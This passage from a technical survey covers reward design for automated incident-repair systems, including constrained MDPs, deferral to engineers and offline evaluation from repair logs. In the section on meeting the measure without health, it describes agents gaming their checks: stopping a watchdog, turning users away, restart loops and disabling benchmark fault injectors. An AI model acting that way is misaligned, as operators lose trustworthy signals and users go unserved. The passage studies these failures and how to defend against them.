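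An action that rejected half of all requests, and so cut average latency from above 50 ms to below 20 ms, would gain at least 0.55 in reward for latency and lose about 0.20 for successful requests. Shaikh and colleagues' program cannot do this, because even its lowest setting admits all of the normal traffic, but a repair system with permission to block traffic could.

The processor score rewards consistency but not efficiency. The program picks its own target of 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent and earns the full score for hitting it. A service that runs at 30 percent with a target of 30 scores as well as one that runs at 90 with a target of 90, though it needs about three times the capacity for the same work. Shaikh and colleagues designed the score this way to keep the program from conflicting with the autoscaler built into Kubernetes, the software that manages the cluster. Only the other terms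 in the reward could give the program a reason to use less capacity.

Shaikh and colleagues tested the weights by raising and lowering each one by 50 percent and recalculating the average reward of every controller in their comparison. Their program stayed ahead in all 12 cases, and in all 81 combinations when they varied the four weights together, where its smallest margin was 0.067. This is good evidence that the program's first place does not depend on the exact weights. However, they rescored finished runs without retraining anything, so the test does not show what the program would have learned from different weights.

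A weighted total can also hide what a controller does. In *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) re-examined an autoscaler that Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini published in 2019. Its cost function gave compliance with the service agreement a weight of 0.90, resources 0.09 and reconfigurations 0.01. Under normal conditions the learned controller made about 1,500 reconfigurations per test window, compared with 56 for a simple threshold rule, but the total cost barely reflected the difference. Raising the reconfiguration weight to 0.30 increased the threshold rule's lead from 99 cost units to 487, though none of the weights they tried changed any winner. They recommend reporting each measure separately so that operators can apply their own weights. In repair, a weighted total could hide restarts in the same way.

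A bonus for success changes the effective weights of failures. *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2026) analyses rewards that subtract a weight w for a missed time limit and add a bonus β for a met one. A miss then scores w + β lower than a success. If an operator considers an urgent miss ten times as bad as an ordinary one and sets the weights to 10 and 1, a bonus of 5 makes the effective penalties 15 and 6, so the urgent miss counts as only two and a half times as bad. In the paper's experiments, this shift alone left a policy up to 10.4 percent above the optimum. Operators can correct it by subtracting the bonus from each weight or by leaving the bonus out.

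### A limit instead of a weight

Khilji and colleagues go further and call it a category error to make a service level objective one term in a sum. An objective is a condition that the system must meet, they argue, so no saving elsewhere should compensate for missing it. They suggest expressing such conditions as hard constraints, for which the standard model is the *constrained MDP*. It keeps the reward r and adds a separate cost c with a limit ε:

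maximize E[Σ r(s, a)] subject to E[Σ c(s, a)] ≤ ε,

where E is the expected value under the policy and the sums run over the steps of an incident. In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, r is 1 for a resolved incident, 0 for a partial repair or an escalation, and negative for a repair that fails or makes matters worse. The cost c marks each false remediation, meaning an executed repair that fails or worsens the incident. The operator chooses the limit, which is 10 percent in the paper's own tests. (The full model also discounts later steps.)

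To solve this, write R for a policy's expected reward and C for its expected cost, and combine them in the Lagrangian

L = R − λ(C − ε),

where the multiplier λ is zero or more. Suppose we pick a policy and an opponent then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy keeps within the limit, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0 (any λ will do if C equals ε exactly), and L equals R. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can make L as low as they like by raising λ. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best one within the limit.

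For any fixed λ, the learner faces an ordinary MDP with the reward r − λc. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − ε)),

where η is a step size. While the cost is over the limit, C − ε is positive, so λ rises and false remediations become more expensive. Once the cost is under the limit, λ falls again, but never below zero.

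In an invented example, a bold repair resolves 80 percent of incidents and is a false remediation in the other 20 percent. A cautious repair resolves 60 percent, with 4 percent false remediations and partial repairs in the rest. If, for simplicity, only resolved incidents count as reward, the bold repair is worth 0.80 − 0.20λ and the cautious one 0.60 − 0.04λ, so the learner chooses the bold one while λ is below 1.25. Suppose λ starts at 0, the limit on false remediations is 10 percent and the step size is 1. In each round of bold repairs, the false remediation rate exceeds the limit by 0.10, so after 13 rounds λ reaches 1.30 and the learner switches to the cautious repair. The cautious repair's rate is 0.06 under the limit, so after one round λ drops to 1.24 and the learner switches back.

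From then on λ hovers around 1.25. The learner uses the bold repair in three of every eight rounds, so it averages exactly 10 percent false remediations and resolves 67.5 percent of incidents. No mixture of the two repairs resolves more within the limit. But the learner uses only one of them in any single round. If an engineer stops training in a round that uses the bold repair and deploys the latest policy, the false remediation rate is 20 percent, twice the limit.

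The multiplier is in effect a weight that training finds. Here it settles at 1.25, so one false remediation cancels out 1.25 resolved incidents. The operator still has to choose a number, but "at most one repair in ten may fail" is easier to discuss than a weight. Further training also adjusts the weight when the repairs change. Suppose that with new hardware, the bold repair resolves 75 percent of incidents and fails in 25 percent. The weight then settles at about 0.71, and the learner uses the bold repair in two rounds out of seven, which keeps false remediations at 10 percent and resolves about 64 percent of incidents. With the weight fixed at 1.25, the learner would stop using the bold repair and resolve only 60 percent.

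Offline learning complicates this, because the learner has to estimate the new policy's failure rate from records of an old one. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* prints an algorithm that, read literally, adjusts λ according to the old operators' failure rate in a sample of recorded decisions, which can differ from the new policy's. The paper also argues for a bound on the failure rate in live use, but the bound assumes that the records cover every situation and action that will occur, and the paper concedes that nobody can verify this in practice.

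Even a policy that meets the limit exactly can cause a disaster, because the limit applies to an average. If c is 1 for every false remediation, a failed restart of a test machine counts the same as one that takes down a region. Weighting each failure by its size helps only partly. If the limit is an average of one disrupted machine per repair, a thousand repairs can meet it even when one of them disrupts 1,000 machines, as long as the rest disrupt none.

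*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* therefore adds a check on each action before execution. The check estimates how widely the action could spread (its blast radius), how hard it would be to undo, and how uncertain the prediction is, and it rejects the action if any of these exceeds a threshold. In the paper's example, restarting a database and clearing a cache both have a 70 percent chance of success, but on a scale from 0 to 1 the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and the cache clearance 0.10. The check can stop an action that the average would allow if the estimates are right, but it will pass a repair whose danger nobody has recorded.

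### Meeting the measure without health

A constraint does not protect a service if the program can change the signal the operator uses to calculate the cost. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes three ways a reward can differ from what its designers want: wrong weights, a poor measure of the right goal, and a scope that leaves out part of the system. In its experiments, learners were trained on nine such rewards in four environments and evaluated by the intended reward. Repair systems are open to all three errors, and they often need the same actions that would exploit them.

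Suppose a learner loses one point for every error report from a watchdog. It has permission to restart or stop any program on the server, including the watchdog, because monitoring software can hang too. While exploring, it stops the watchdog on a broken server. The reports stop and the penalty falls to zero, so training makes that action more likely, even though users still get no answer from the server.

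Something similar is possible on test systems where language-model agents repair deliberately broken applications. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that in two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, an agent can find and disable the program that injects the fault. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent in an early version of one of its tasks used a flaw in the environment to run code on the machine that graded the repair.

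The countermeasure is an independent probe, which runs on machines the repair system has no permission to change. A missing report should also count as a failure, as it does in Incident-Arena. But a probe tests only the requests it sends. If it loads a shop's front page once a minute, a learner can pass the test by keeping the front page up while the checkout is broken.

A learner can lower the measured error rate by turning users away, without any access to the monitoring. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a minute, and the 100 that need a corrupted database fail. The error rate is 10 percent. If the learner changes the routing so that those 100 requests never reach the service, the error rate falls to zero because the remaining 900 all succeed, but the same 100 requests still go unanswered. Removing the learner's ability to block traffic would also remove a legitimate way to protect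 an overloaded service.

A learner did much the same in the simulated traffic of *Correlated Proxies* (2024). It controlled some of the cars joining a highway and was rewarded for the average speed of all cars, but the designers wanted a short average commute. It permanently stopped a car on the on-ramp, which kept the highway traffic moving fast but prevented the cars behind it from joining.

Measuring from the user's side catches this, as long as the repair system cannot influence who gets measured. Incident-Arena keeps sending fresh traffic after the agent has finished, and checks error rate, latency and the share of useful responses. Artificial traffic leaves out users nobody thought to imitate, such as those with an old version of an app. Reports from real users' devices include them, but a device that can't connect may not send a report, and people who give up stop producing failed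 requests.

Restarting to reset a counter is harder to tell apart from real repair. Suppose an alert fires when a program has logged 100 errors since it started, and a fault produces ten errors a minute. Restarting the program every nine minutes keeps the count at 90 or below, so the alert never fires, but requests keep failing at the same rate and each restart may break a few more. AIR would penalize a learner for doing this by rebooting the virtual machine, but not for restarting a program inside it.

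ITBench counts an incident as mitigated when its alert clears. According to Clark and colleagues, a generic loop of restarts passes 8 of its 18 mitigation problems without fixing the defect. A restart that gets users served again is a useful repair even if the defect remains, but a cleared alert does not show whether users are being served. Clark and colleagues' own benchmark instead checks the success of user requests and the state of the running system.

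Held-out checks, which the learner never receives as a reward, can test whether a repair lasts. After each repair, Fu and colleagues restart the affected service or trigger the fault again, and they confirm that protected data is intact. Of 1,948 failed runs, 782 involved a change that was in place when the agent finished but did not survive the restart or the next trigger. In 756, a group that can overlap with the 782, the agent declared success while the service was still outside its normal range. Fu and colleagues put many of these early declarations down to agents not knowing when they were done, so they are not all attempts to fool the test. But a reward paid at the moment of declaration could have reinforced either mistake. The graded period after the repair lasts three minutes, so a memory leak that takes a day to crash a program could pass. (A longer wait would make it harder to tell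 which action caused the result.)

If a service is outside the reward's scope, the learner can harm it without penalty. Suppose services A and B run on separate hosts, and the reward includes only A's latency. The learner moves a heavy background job from A's host to B's. A's latency falls from 90 ms to 40 ms, and B's rises from 40 ms to 110 ms. The learner is rewarded for the 50 ms improvement, even though the two services' combined latency rises by 20 ms. This can happen without any incentive to harm B, because the move would earn the same reward if B's host were empty.

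The obvious remedy is to penalise a repair for harm to neighbouring services. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* offers one way to do this with its blast-radius estimate. The training labels record whether the latency, error rate or resource use of each service in the application departed from normal within 60 seconds of an action. The estimate averages over all services, so in an application with 40 services, damage to the payment service adds only 1/40 even when it is certain to happen. Giving important services more weight would fix that, but the estimate would still miss damage that takes longer than a minute to appear or that affects another company's application.

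Fu and colleagues instead limit what the agent may change, and 448 of the failed runs broke such a limit. In 261 of the 439 such runs with a full record, the agent changed a different subsystem from the one with the fault. A list of permitted changes catches this without an estimate of harm, but it misses permitted changes that overload a neighbouring service.

Telling a program not to take shortcuts is weaker than any of these checks. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) studied language-model agents that set up software and sometimes made a substitute when a required component was missing. Telling them not to do this reduced the behaviour but did not end it, and some agents broke rules they had just quoted. The samples were small.

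*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, argues that fixing known loopholes before training is also not enough, because a policy may discover shortcuts as it improves that people find hard to predict. The paper adds a monitor that reviews the agent's behaviour during training as well as the final result. In a repair system, such a monitor could flag every attempt to stop a watchdog or reroute users, though it too depends on recognizing the shortcut.

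Held-out checks lose their value if engineers later train on them. *SRE-Marathon* suggests that its measures, which come from system records rather than a model's judgement, could serve as training objectives. They may well be better objectives than a cleared alert. But an operator who trains on them needs other evidence to judge the result, such as customer complaints or a manual review of a random sample of repairs.

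## Theory: when to act and when to call a person

The reward for repairs also determines how likely a repair must be to work before the system makes it without calling an engineer. Operators can calculate this threshold from the values they assign to a successful repair, a failed repair and a call to an engineer. Its accuracy depends on the estimates used to calculate it, and it assumes that an engineer is free to answer and that the service can recover from a mistake.

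### The threshold

Suppose a repair succeeds with probability p. The incident lasts c minutes if the repair succeeds and F minutes if it fails. If the system calls an engineer at once, the incident lasts E minutes. Acting takes pc + (1 − p)F minutes on average, so as long as E lies between c and F, the system should act when

p > (F − E) / (F − c).

With c = 2, E = 20 and F = 60, the threshold is 40/58, or 0.69. If a failed repair leads to a ten-hour outage, F is 600 and the threshold is 0.97.

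If a failed repair only delays the call to the engineer by two minutes, F is c + E = 22 and the threshold is c/E, or 0.10. This is the rule from the repair ladder, with a person as the last rung. The thresholds of 0.10 and 0.97 differ only because of how much damage a failed repair does.

Many designs use points instead of minutes. In the reward from *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, a resolved incident earns 1, an escalation 0 and a failed repair −k. If a repair succeeds with probability p and otherwise fails, acting earns p − k(1 − p) on average, so the learner should act when p is greater than k/(1 + k). This threshold is 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.9 for k = 9. An engineer who chooses k therefore also chooses the threshold, perhaps without realizing it.

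To agree with the figures in minutes, k has to equal (F − E)/(E − c). This is 2.2 when F is 60 and 32 when F is 600, so one value of k can't suit both repairs. A limit on false remediations also changes the threshold, because the multiplier λ adds to the penalty for failure. With k = 1 and λ = 1.25, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.69.

The same reward gives 0 for a partial repair, so the learner acts whenever the chance of success is more than k times the chance of failure. With k = 2, it would try a repair that succeeds 10 percent of the time, fails 2 percent of the time and otherwise leaves the incident partly fixed. An engineer would still have to finish most of these incidents, and would start later.

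### From the reject option to learning to defer

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, trace this line of research back to Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on classifiers that may decline to classify a case for a fixed penalty, called the reject option. If the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a mistake and d for declining, the formula above gives a threshold of 1 − d. If d is 0.1, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 90 percent sure.

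In learning with rejection, a program learns from data when to answer and when to decline. Minimizing the total loss directly takes too much computation, so researchers train on substitute loss functions that are easier to minimize. The penalty for declining is usually fixed, as if the person who takes over always did equally well.

Learning to defer also models how well the person performs. The program minimizes the sum of its own errors on the cases it keeps, the person's errors on the cases it hands over, and a penalty for asking. Suppose our engineer resolves 90 percent of incidents in 20 minutes and the rest in 200. E is then 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 200 = 38 minutes, and for F = 60 the threshold falls from 0.69 to 0.38. If the long incidents are mostly network faults, the system should attempt more network repairs itself and keep the higher threshold for everything else.

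Both p and E are difficult to learn from records, because each incident usually provides evidence about only one of them. When the system's repair works, nobody finds out how long the engineer would have taken. When the engineer takes over, the record shows what worked but often not whether the system's choice would have worked too. A system that starts by underestimating a good repair may therefore escalate every time and never correct the mistake.

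Lykouris and Weng study a similar problem in content moderation, where a program decides whether posts stay on a platform and sends some to human reviewers. Only reviewed posts produce reliable labels for training, so the program sends some posts to reviewers mainly because the labels would improve later decisions. It keeps at most one such post waiting at a time, and reviewers take that post first. A repair program might similarly ask the engineer, during an escalated incident, whether the proposed repair would have worked. This takes some of the engineer's attention but doesn't put the service at risk.

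### Why one confidence number is not enough

The formula needs the true chance of success, which can differ from the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if the repairs it gives an 80 percent chance work 80 percent of the time. Suppose they work only 65 percent of the time. With F = 60, the system acts because 0.80 is above the threshold, and its incidents last 22.3 minutes on average, slightly longer than the 20 minutes they would take with a call. With F = 600, if the model's confidence is 98 percent but the true chance is 94 percent, incidents last 37.9 minutes on average, almost twice as long as with a call.

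High thresholds are also hard to check against records. A repair that fails 6 percent of the time has about a one-in-seven chance of failing no more than three times in 100 attempts, and so appearing to meet the 0.97 threshold. Calibration errors also loosen the limits on constrained policies. In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, the error in the learned values is added to the bound on false remediations. An error of up to 5 percentage points turns a 10 percent limit into a 15 percent bound, before allowing for sampling error. According to the paper, even this bound is not a formal guarantee, because it holds only if the records cover every case that will occur.

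Even a calibrated model can be badly wrong about an unfamiliar fault, because calibration holds only on average, over cases like those in the records. The paper therefore trains five predictors on different random samples of the records and measures how far they disagree. Suppose all five predict an 80 percent chance of success for one incident, while for another, four predict 95 percent and one predicts 20 percent. The average is 80 percent both times, but the disagreement in the second incident is a reason to call a person. This check can also fail, because models trained on the same records may share a mistake.

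Two repairs with the same chance of success may also need different thresholds if one is harder to undo. The paper defines an action's reversibility as the chance that an attempt to undo it succeeds in time, and estimates this from logs of past rollbacks. In its example, a database restart has a reversibility of 0.25 and a cache clearance has 0.98.

We can apply the formula to these figures using invented durations. Suppose a failed repair that can be undone leads to a 27-minute incident, with seven minutes to try it, notice the failure and undo it, then 20 for the engineer. If it can't be undone, the incident lasts 600 minutes. For the cache clearance, F is 0.98 × 27 + 0.02 × 600 = 38.5 minutes, and the threshold is 0.51. For the database restart, F is about 457 minutes and the threshold is 0.96. If both repairs have a 70 percent chance of success, the system should clear the cache without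 asking but call an engineer before it restarts the database.

These figures count downtime for only one service, and a wider blast radius raises the threshold. If a failed repair is certain to be reversible, F is 27 service-minutes and the threshold is 0.28. If the same failure also takes down six other services for those 27 minutes, F rises to 189 service-minutes and the threshold to 0.90.

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* checks each risk against its own limit instead of combining them in F, so a high chance of success can't compensate for a repair that is hard to undo. In one of its test incidents, a network fault cut off part of a payment service. The repair with the highest score was a restart that could have corrupted transactions in progress. The system rejected it because its estimated irreversibility was 0.59, above the limit of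 0.55. It drained the service's connections instead, which resolved the incident in 52 seconds. Separate limits protect against overconfidence about success, but a person still has to choose them sensibly, as the restart exceeded its limit by only 0.04.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) instead changes the reward, subtracting λ(1 − Φ) for every action, where Φ is the action's estimated reversibility. It also adds a rollback step to the learning algorithm. The penalty applies even when the action works. In repair, that could discourage a reimage that nearly always succeeds, whereas the formula above includes irreversibility only when the repair fails.

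In practice, Facebook's 2020 system uses a confidence threshold for each repair, based on costs and benefits. One tool first tries standard remediations, and another next tries lower-level ones such as firmware upgrades and reimaging. If these fail, the system opens a ticket for a technician. A learned model then predicts a repair for tickets where the automation had no suggestion or had suggested something that did not work.

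Such thresholds can be low. Suppose a technician would need 60 minutes to diagnose and fix a server, while trying a predicted reboot first takes 10 minutes and trying a predicted memory replacement takes 20. If a wrong prediction wastes only that time, the reboot is worth trying when its chance of working is above one in six, and the replacement when its chance is above one in three. The thresholds can be this low because a technician is already due to handle the ticket. They would be too low for a repair that could damage a healthy service.

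### When engineers have limited time

So far, E has included only downtime, but each call also interrupts someone. Suppose the system calls the engineer as soon as an incident starts and meanwhile tries a harmless two-minute repair with an 80 percent chance of success. The average incident then lasts 5.6 minutes. If the system instead tries the repair first and calls only if it fails, the average is 6.0 minutes. Calling at once saves 24 seconds per incident on average, but four out of five calls are unnecessary.

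A fixed budget of calls is one way to protect engineers. The table shows four invented incidents on one night, with c = 2 and E = 20.

| Incident | Chance that the repair works | Minutes if it fails | Average minutes if the system acts | Minutes saved by calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 percent | 60 | 22.3 | 2.3 |
| B | 40 percent | 60 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
| C | 90 percent | 600 | 61.8 | 41.8 |
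| D | 95 percent | 60 | 4.9 | −15.1 |

Without a budget, the system should call about A, B and C. With only two calls, it should call about B and C, even though it is much more confident about C than about A. A rule that used the calls for the least certain repairs would choose A and B and lose about 40 minutes on average. The budget has the same effect as adding minutes to E for each call. With 10 minutes added, the threshold is 0.52 for the incidents with F = 60 and 0.95 for C, so the system calls about B and C.

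In practice, the system doesn't know what will happen later that night. If it uses both calls by midnight, it has none left for a serious failure at three. Lykouris and Weng replace the fixed budget with a queue, so extra requests are allowed but each one delays others. Human attention is extremely scarce in their setting. They cite figures from Facebook for 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers.

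They criticize the usual practice of sending a post to reviewers when its estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds. Reviewers don't always help most in the middle of that range, because harm varies a lot around the average for some types of post and hardly varies for others. Fixed thresholds also send too many posts when reviewers are busy and too few when they are free. Their algorithm sends a post only if the expected loss from leaving the decision to the program, multiplied by a weight, exceeds the delay that the post would add. It estimates this delay from the number of posts of the same type already waiting.

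Lykouris and Weng compare policies with a benchmark that has the same limited number of reviewers. If a platform relies on the program alone or on people alone, the average loss above the benchmark grows at least in proportion to how long posts stay in circulation. With their algorithm, it grows only with the square root of that time, and they prove that no deterministic policy can make it grow more slowly. The model assumes that reviewers are always right, but engineers make mistakes. The program also makes a provisional decision about each post awaiting review, whereas an incident awaiting an engineer may leave users without service.

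By the same reasoning, the repair threshold changes with the queue. Suppose one engineer handles incidents in order and spends 20 minutes on each.

| Incidents ahead in the queue | E | Threshold if a failed repair always means 60 minutes | Threshold if a failed repair means E + 40 minutes | Threshold if a failed repair means E + 580 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
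| 2 | 60 | Always act | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 120 | Always act | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The third column overstates the case for acting. A failed repair usually ends in a call, which waits in the same queue, so F rises along with E. In the last two columns, which allow for this, the threshold still falls as the queue grows, but much less for repairs that could cause a long outage.

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* learns such a rule from data. Its gate estimates the benefit of escalating from the on-call load, how critical the service is, the severity of the incident, the number of other services that depend on the broken one, and the confidence of the diagnosis. The system acts only if the value of the repair is greater than that benefit. On the paper's test system, the gate escalated less often as load grew, and its escalation rate fell further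 than that of a fixed threshold. The aim is to save engineers' attention for ambiguous incidents.

The gate's training examples record whether an operator's repair caused a false remediation, but not how long an engineer would have taken to respond. The gate can therefore learn to escalate less under load only from which repairs failed, not from the delay that justifies the rule. The paper's simulated operators escalated more often when load was high and confidence low. This would have removed many doubtful repairs from the busy periods, and may have made acting under load look safer than it was.

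A more basic objection to escalating less under load is that load tends to peak during the worst incidents. One bad configuration change can break hundreds of servers and set off hundreds of alerts. A restart that normally works 80 percent of the time may then work only 30 percent of the time, because the servers restart with the same bad configuration. Failed repairs also do more harm, since they take servers out of service when few are spare. With five incidents waiting, a system that still uses F = E + 40 would have a threshold of 0.25, so it would attempt the restart even if it correctly estimated the chance of success at 30 percent. If a failure now adds 580 minutes rather than 40, the threshold should be 0.83.

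Operators can escalate less in busy periods and still limit this danger. They can group alerts that seem to share a cause, so that a hundred broken servers lead to one call. They can let load change only the confidence threshold, and keep the limits on blast radius and reversibility fixed. They can also cap the number of repairs in progress, as Facebook does to keep enough servers running for its services. The cap works even when the system hasn't recognized the common cause, because it stops the system from making the same mistake on every machine at once.

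### Mistakes that no one can undo

All these calculations give failure a finite penalty, which successes can offset. This makes little sense if the system deletes the only copy of a customer's data. The usual guarantees for learning programs have the same weakness. They typically state that the average *regret* per decision approaches zero, where regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with a good policy. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all such results assume that no single mistake does too much harm. Under that assumption, the learner can try everything, because later successes make up for early failures.

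Plaut and colleagues study a learner that can instead ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current case. They assume that what the mentor does in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case. The aim is to maximize the chance of never causing a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. This chance is the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each decision, so small risks accumulate. A policy that is safe at each decision with 99.99 percent probability has about a 37 percent chance of getting through 10,000 decisions. They therefore require the total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as the number of decisions grows.

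Their first result is that a learner that asks about a shrinking fraction of cases is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. To prove this, they divide the possible cases into many more groups than the learner will ask about, and choose the safe action in each group independently. The learner therefore has to guess in most groups. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but there are enough of them to make a catastrophe almost inevitable.

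The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a program could learn if no mistake were catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues then give an algorithm that keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and usually follows one of them. It asks for help at random intervals to update the weights. It also asks whenever the current case is too far from every earlier case in which the mentor took the action the algorithm is considering. The total regret and the fraction of cases that need help both approach zero.

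Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to MDPs in which the learner cannot recover from some states. They also criticize a common way of measuring regret, which compares the learner with a good policy starting from whatever state the learner has reached. By that measure, a system that has destroyed its data does as well as possible from then on, because no action can help. They instead compare the learner with a mentor who started from the same point and kept the data. By this stricter measure, their learner's average regret approaches zero, as does its rate of asking for help.

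Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The bound on calls grows almost as fast as the number of decisions when each case has many features. Leaving out constants, it allows about 100,000 calls in a million decisions if two numbers describe each case, and about 530,000 if ten do. The algorithm also needs to measure perfectly how similar two cases are and to observe the whole state, which repair systems often can't do. For example, two unresponsive database servers may look identical when one has a replica and can be wiped safely, while the other holds the only copy of its data. The theorem also assumes that the mentor answers every request immediately, which a busy on-call engineer can't do.

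In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe a Bayesian agent that assigns a probability to each of a set of possible models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β, then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. Suppose the agent assigns 90 percent probability to a model in which a restart is harmless, 6 percent to one in which it corrupts data, and the rest to a few unlikely models. At β = 0.80, the agent considers only the first model. At β = 0.95, it also includes the second and plans as if the restart would corrupt data.

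The agent hands control to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better than this pessimistic plan, or when the plan's worst case has zero value. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the chance of asking falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a chosen class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very likely never be the first to cause it. For instance, if no repair has ever deleted the last copy of a database, the agent is very unlikely to do so before the mentor does. No one has to list the dangerous events, but the agent's set of models must include the true one, and the calculation is intractable in general.

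Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor may not recognize a dangerous sequence of actions in time to stop it, even if the mentor would never take those actions. Handing an incident over to an engineer may therefore be safer than asking the engineer to approve a repair they would not have thought of.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a simpler agent. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it initially believes that rewards as low as −L are possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore expects that trying anything new could gain it little and might lose it a great deal. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. If L is 100 and the agent otherwise expects 0.9 per step, it hands over control once it estimates about a 2 percent chance of being stuck with the worst reward.

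The agent also follows a mentor at random times to learn better strategies. The chance that it starts doing so falls from 10 percent at step 1,000 to 1 percent at step 1,000,000. Unlike Cohen and Hutter, Ebtekar and Cohen prove how quickly the agent catches up with its best mentor. They contrast their rule with learning to defer, which compares the learned success rates of the program and the person. Their agent can ask for help when it has no useful success rate to compare, but it too is an idealized design that no computer can run exactly.

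In other work, the person helps after the mistake. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents on simulated control tasks to avoid states from which they could not recover alone, and to ask for help if they entered one. Their example is a robot arm that pushes an object off a table. A person can put the object back, just as an engineer can rebuild a server, but asking for help afterwards cannot bring back data if the only copy is lost.

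In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a learner with no mentor. It can either follow an existing policy, whose losses have no limit, or do nothing for a reward of zero. They show that a learner that always acts in the first round, without checking how unfamiliar the case is, can have infinite expected regret. Their algorithm acts only on cases close enough to familiar ones, and stops where the evidence already shows that acting does harm. If every case is far from familiar, though, no algorithm can safely learn when to act. Their model also assumes that doing nothing is always safe. But during an outage, doing nothing leaves users without service, and if a disk is filling up, waiting can destroy data.

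## Evidence from repair records

Offline learning avoids the risks of exploration, because the program studies records of past repairs and tries nothing new on the live system. *Making life better one large system at a time* (2012) describes Microsoft Autopilot's repair log, which contains watchdog reports, the state of each computer and the repair chosen. It raises the question of whether engineers could use this log to evaluate the current rules and compute better ones. Li, Zha and colleagues (2023) addressed another kind of failure in *Mitigating Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems with Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They used existing logs to train a program that drops some requests when a service is overloaded, partly because programs that must collect fresh data struggle to get enough variety.

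But the old rules decided which incidents got which repair. A program that ignores this can draw the wrong conclusion from perfectly accurate records.

### Why rebooting looks safer than it is

Suppose a company has records of 1,000 incidents, 800 mild and 200 severe. Its rules usually reboot the server in a mild incident and replace it in a severe one.

| Incidents | Rebooted | Reboots that failed | Replaced | Replacements that failed |
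|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 mild | 720 | 36 (5 percent) | 80 | 2 (2.5 percent) |
| 200 severe | 20 | 10 (50 percent) | 180 | 36 (20 percent) |
| All 1,000 | 740 | 46 (6.2 percent) | 260 | 38 (14.6 percent) |

Replacement fails less often than rebooting in both mild and severe incidents. Yet in the totals in the bottom row, it fails more than twice as often, because most replacements were for severe incidents and hardly any reboots were. Severity is a *confounder*, meaning that it affects both the choice of repair and the result. A learner that compared only the totals would reboot every server and predict that 6.2 percent of reboots would fail, when 14 percent would.

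To correct for this, we can give more weight to repairs that the old rules seldom chose. The rules rebooted 90 percent of mild incidents, so each reboot stands for 1/0.9, or about 1.11, mild incidents. They rebooted only 10 percent of severe incidents, so each of those reboots stands for ten severe incidents. The 36 failures among mild incidents then count as 40, and the ten among severe incidents count as 100. Rebooting all 1,000 servers would have led to about 140 failures, or 14 percent. For replacement, the two failures in mild incidents count as 20 and the 36 in severe incidents count as 40, so replacing all 1,000 servers would have led to about 60 failures, or 6 percent.

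This method is *inverse propensity weighting*. The propensity is the probability that the old rules would choose the recorded action, given what they observed. The estimated average cost of a new policy π is

V(π) = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / e(aᵢ | xᵢ)] yᵢ,

where xᵢ is what the system observed in incident i, aᵢ is the recorded repair, yᵢ is its cost, e is the propensity and n is the number of incidents. The formula also works for policies that treat incidents differently. Rebooting every mild incident and replacing every severe one would fail in (40 + 40) / 1,000, or 8 percent, of cases. Replacing everything has a lower failure rate, but an operator who counts downtime may still prefer to reboot in mild incidents, since replacement takes much longer.

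Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Most of the 14 percent comes from 20 servers. If seven of their reboots had failed instead of ten, the estimate would have been 11 percent. A repair that fails half the time has about a one-in-eight chance of failing seven times or fewer in 20. Weighting also requires knowing the propensities. A system like Azure's Narya, which chooses partly at random, can calculate them, but most repair systems don't record them, so engineers have to estimate them from the same log.

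Weighting can't help with a repair that the old rules never tried. If they had never rebooted a server in a severe incident, that propensity would be zero and there would be no such reboots to weight. The formula would still return a failure rate of 4 percent for rebooting everything, because the sum would include no failures from severe incidents.

Weighting also cannot correct for a cause that nobody recorded. If the log omitted severity, the estimated propensities would be 74 percent for rebooting and 26 percent for replacement in every incident, and weighting would give the same misleading failure rates as before, 6.2 and 14.6 percent. This is a particular danger when people choose the repairs. An engineer may replace a server because its disk makes a grinding noise, which no log mentions. Records of repairs chosen by an automatic rule are safer in this respect, because the rule can react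 only to its inputs. If the log contains all of those inputs, it contains every confounder that influenced the choice.

### Repairs with little evidence

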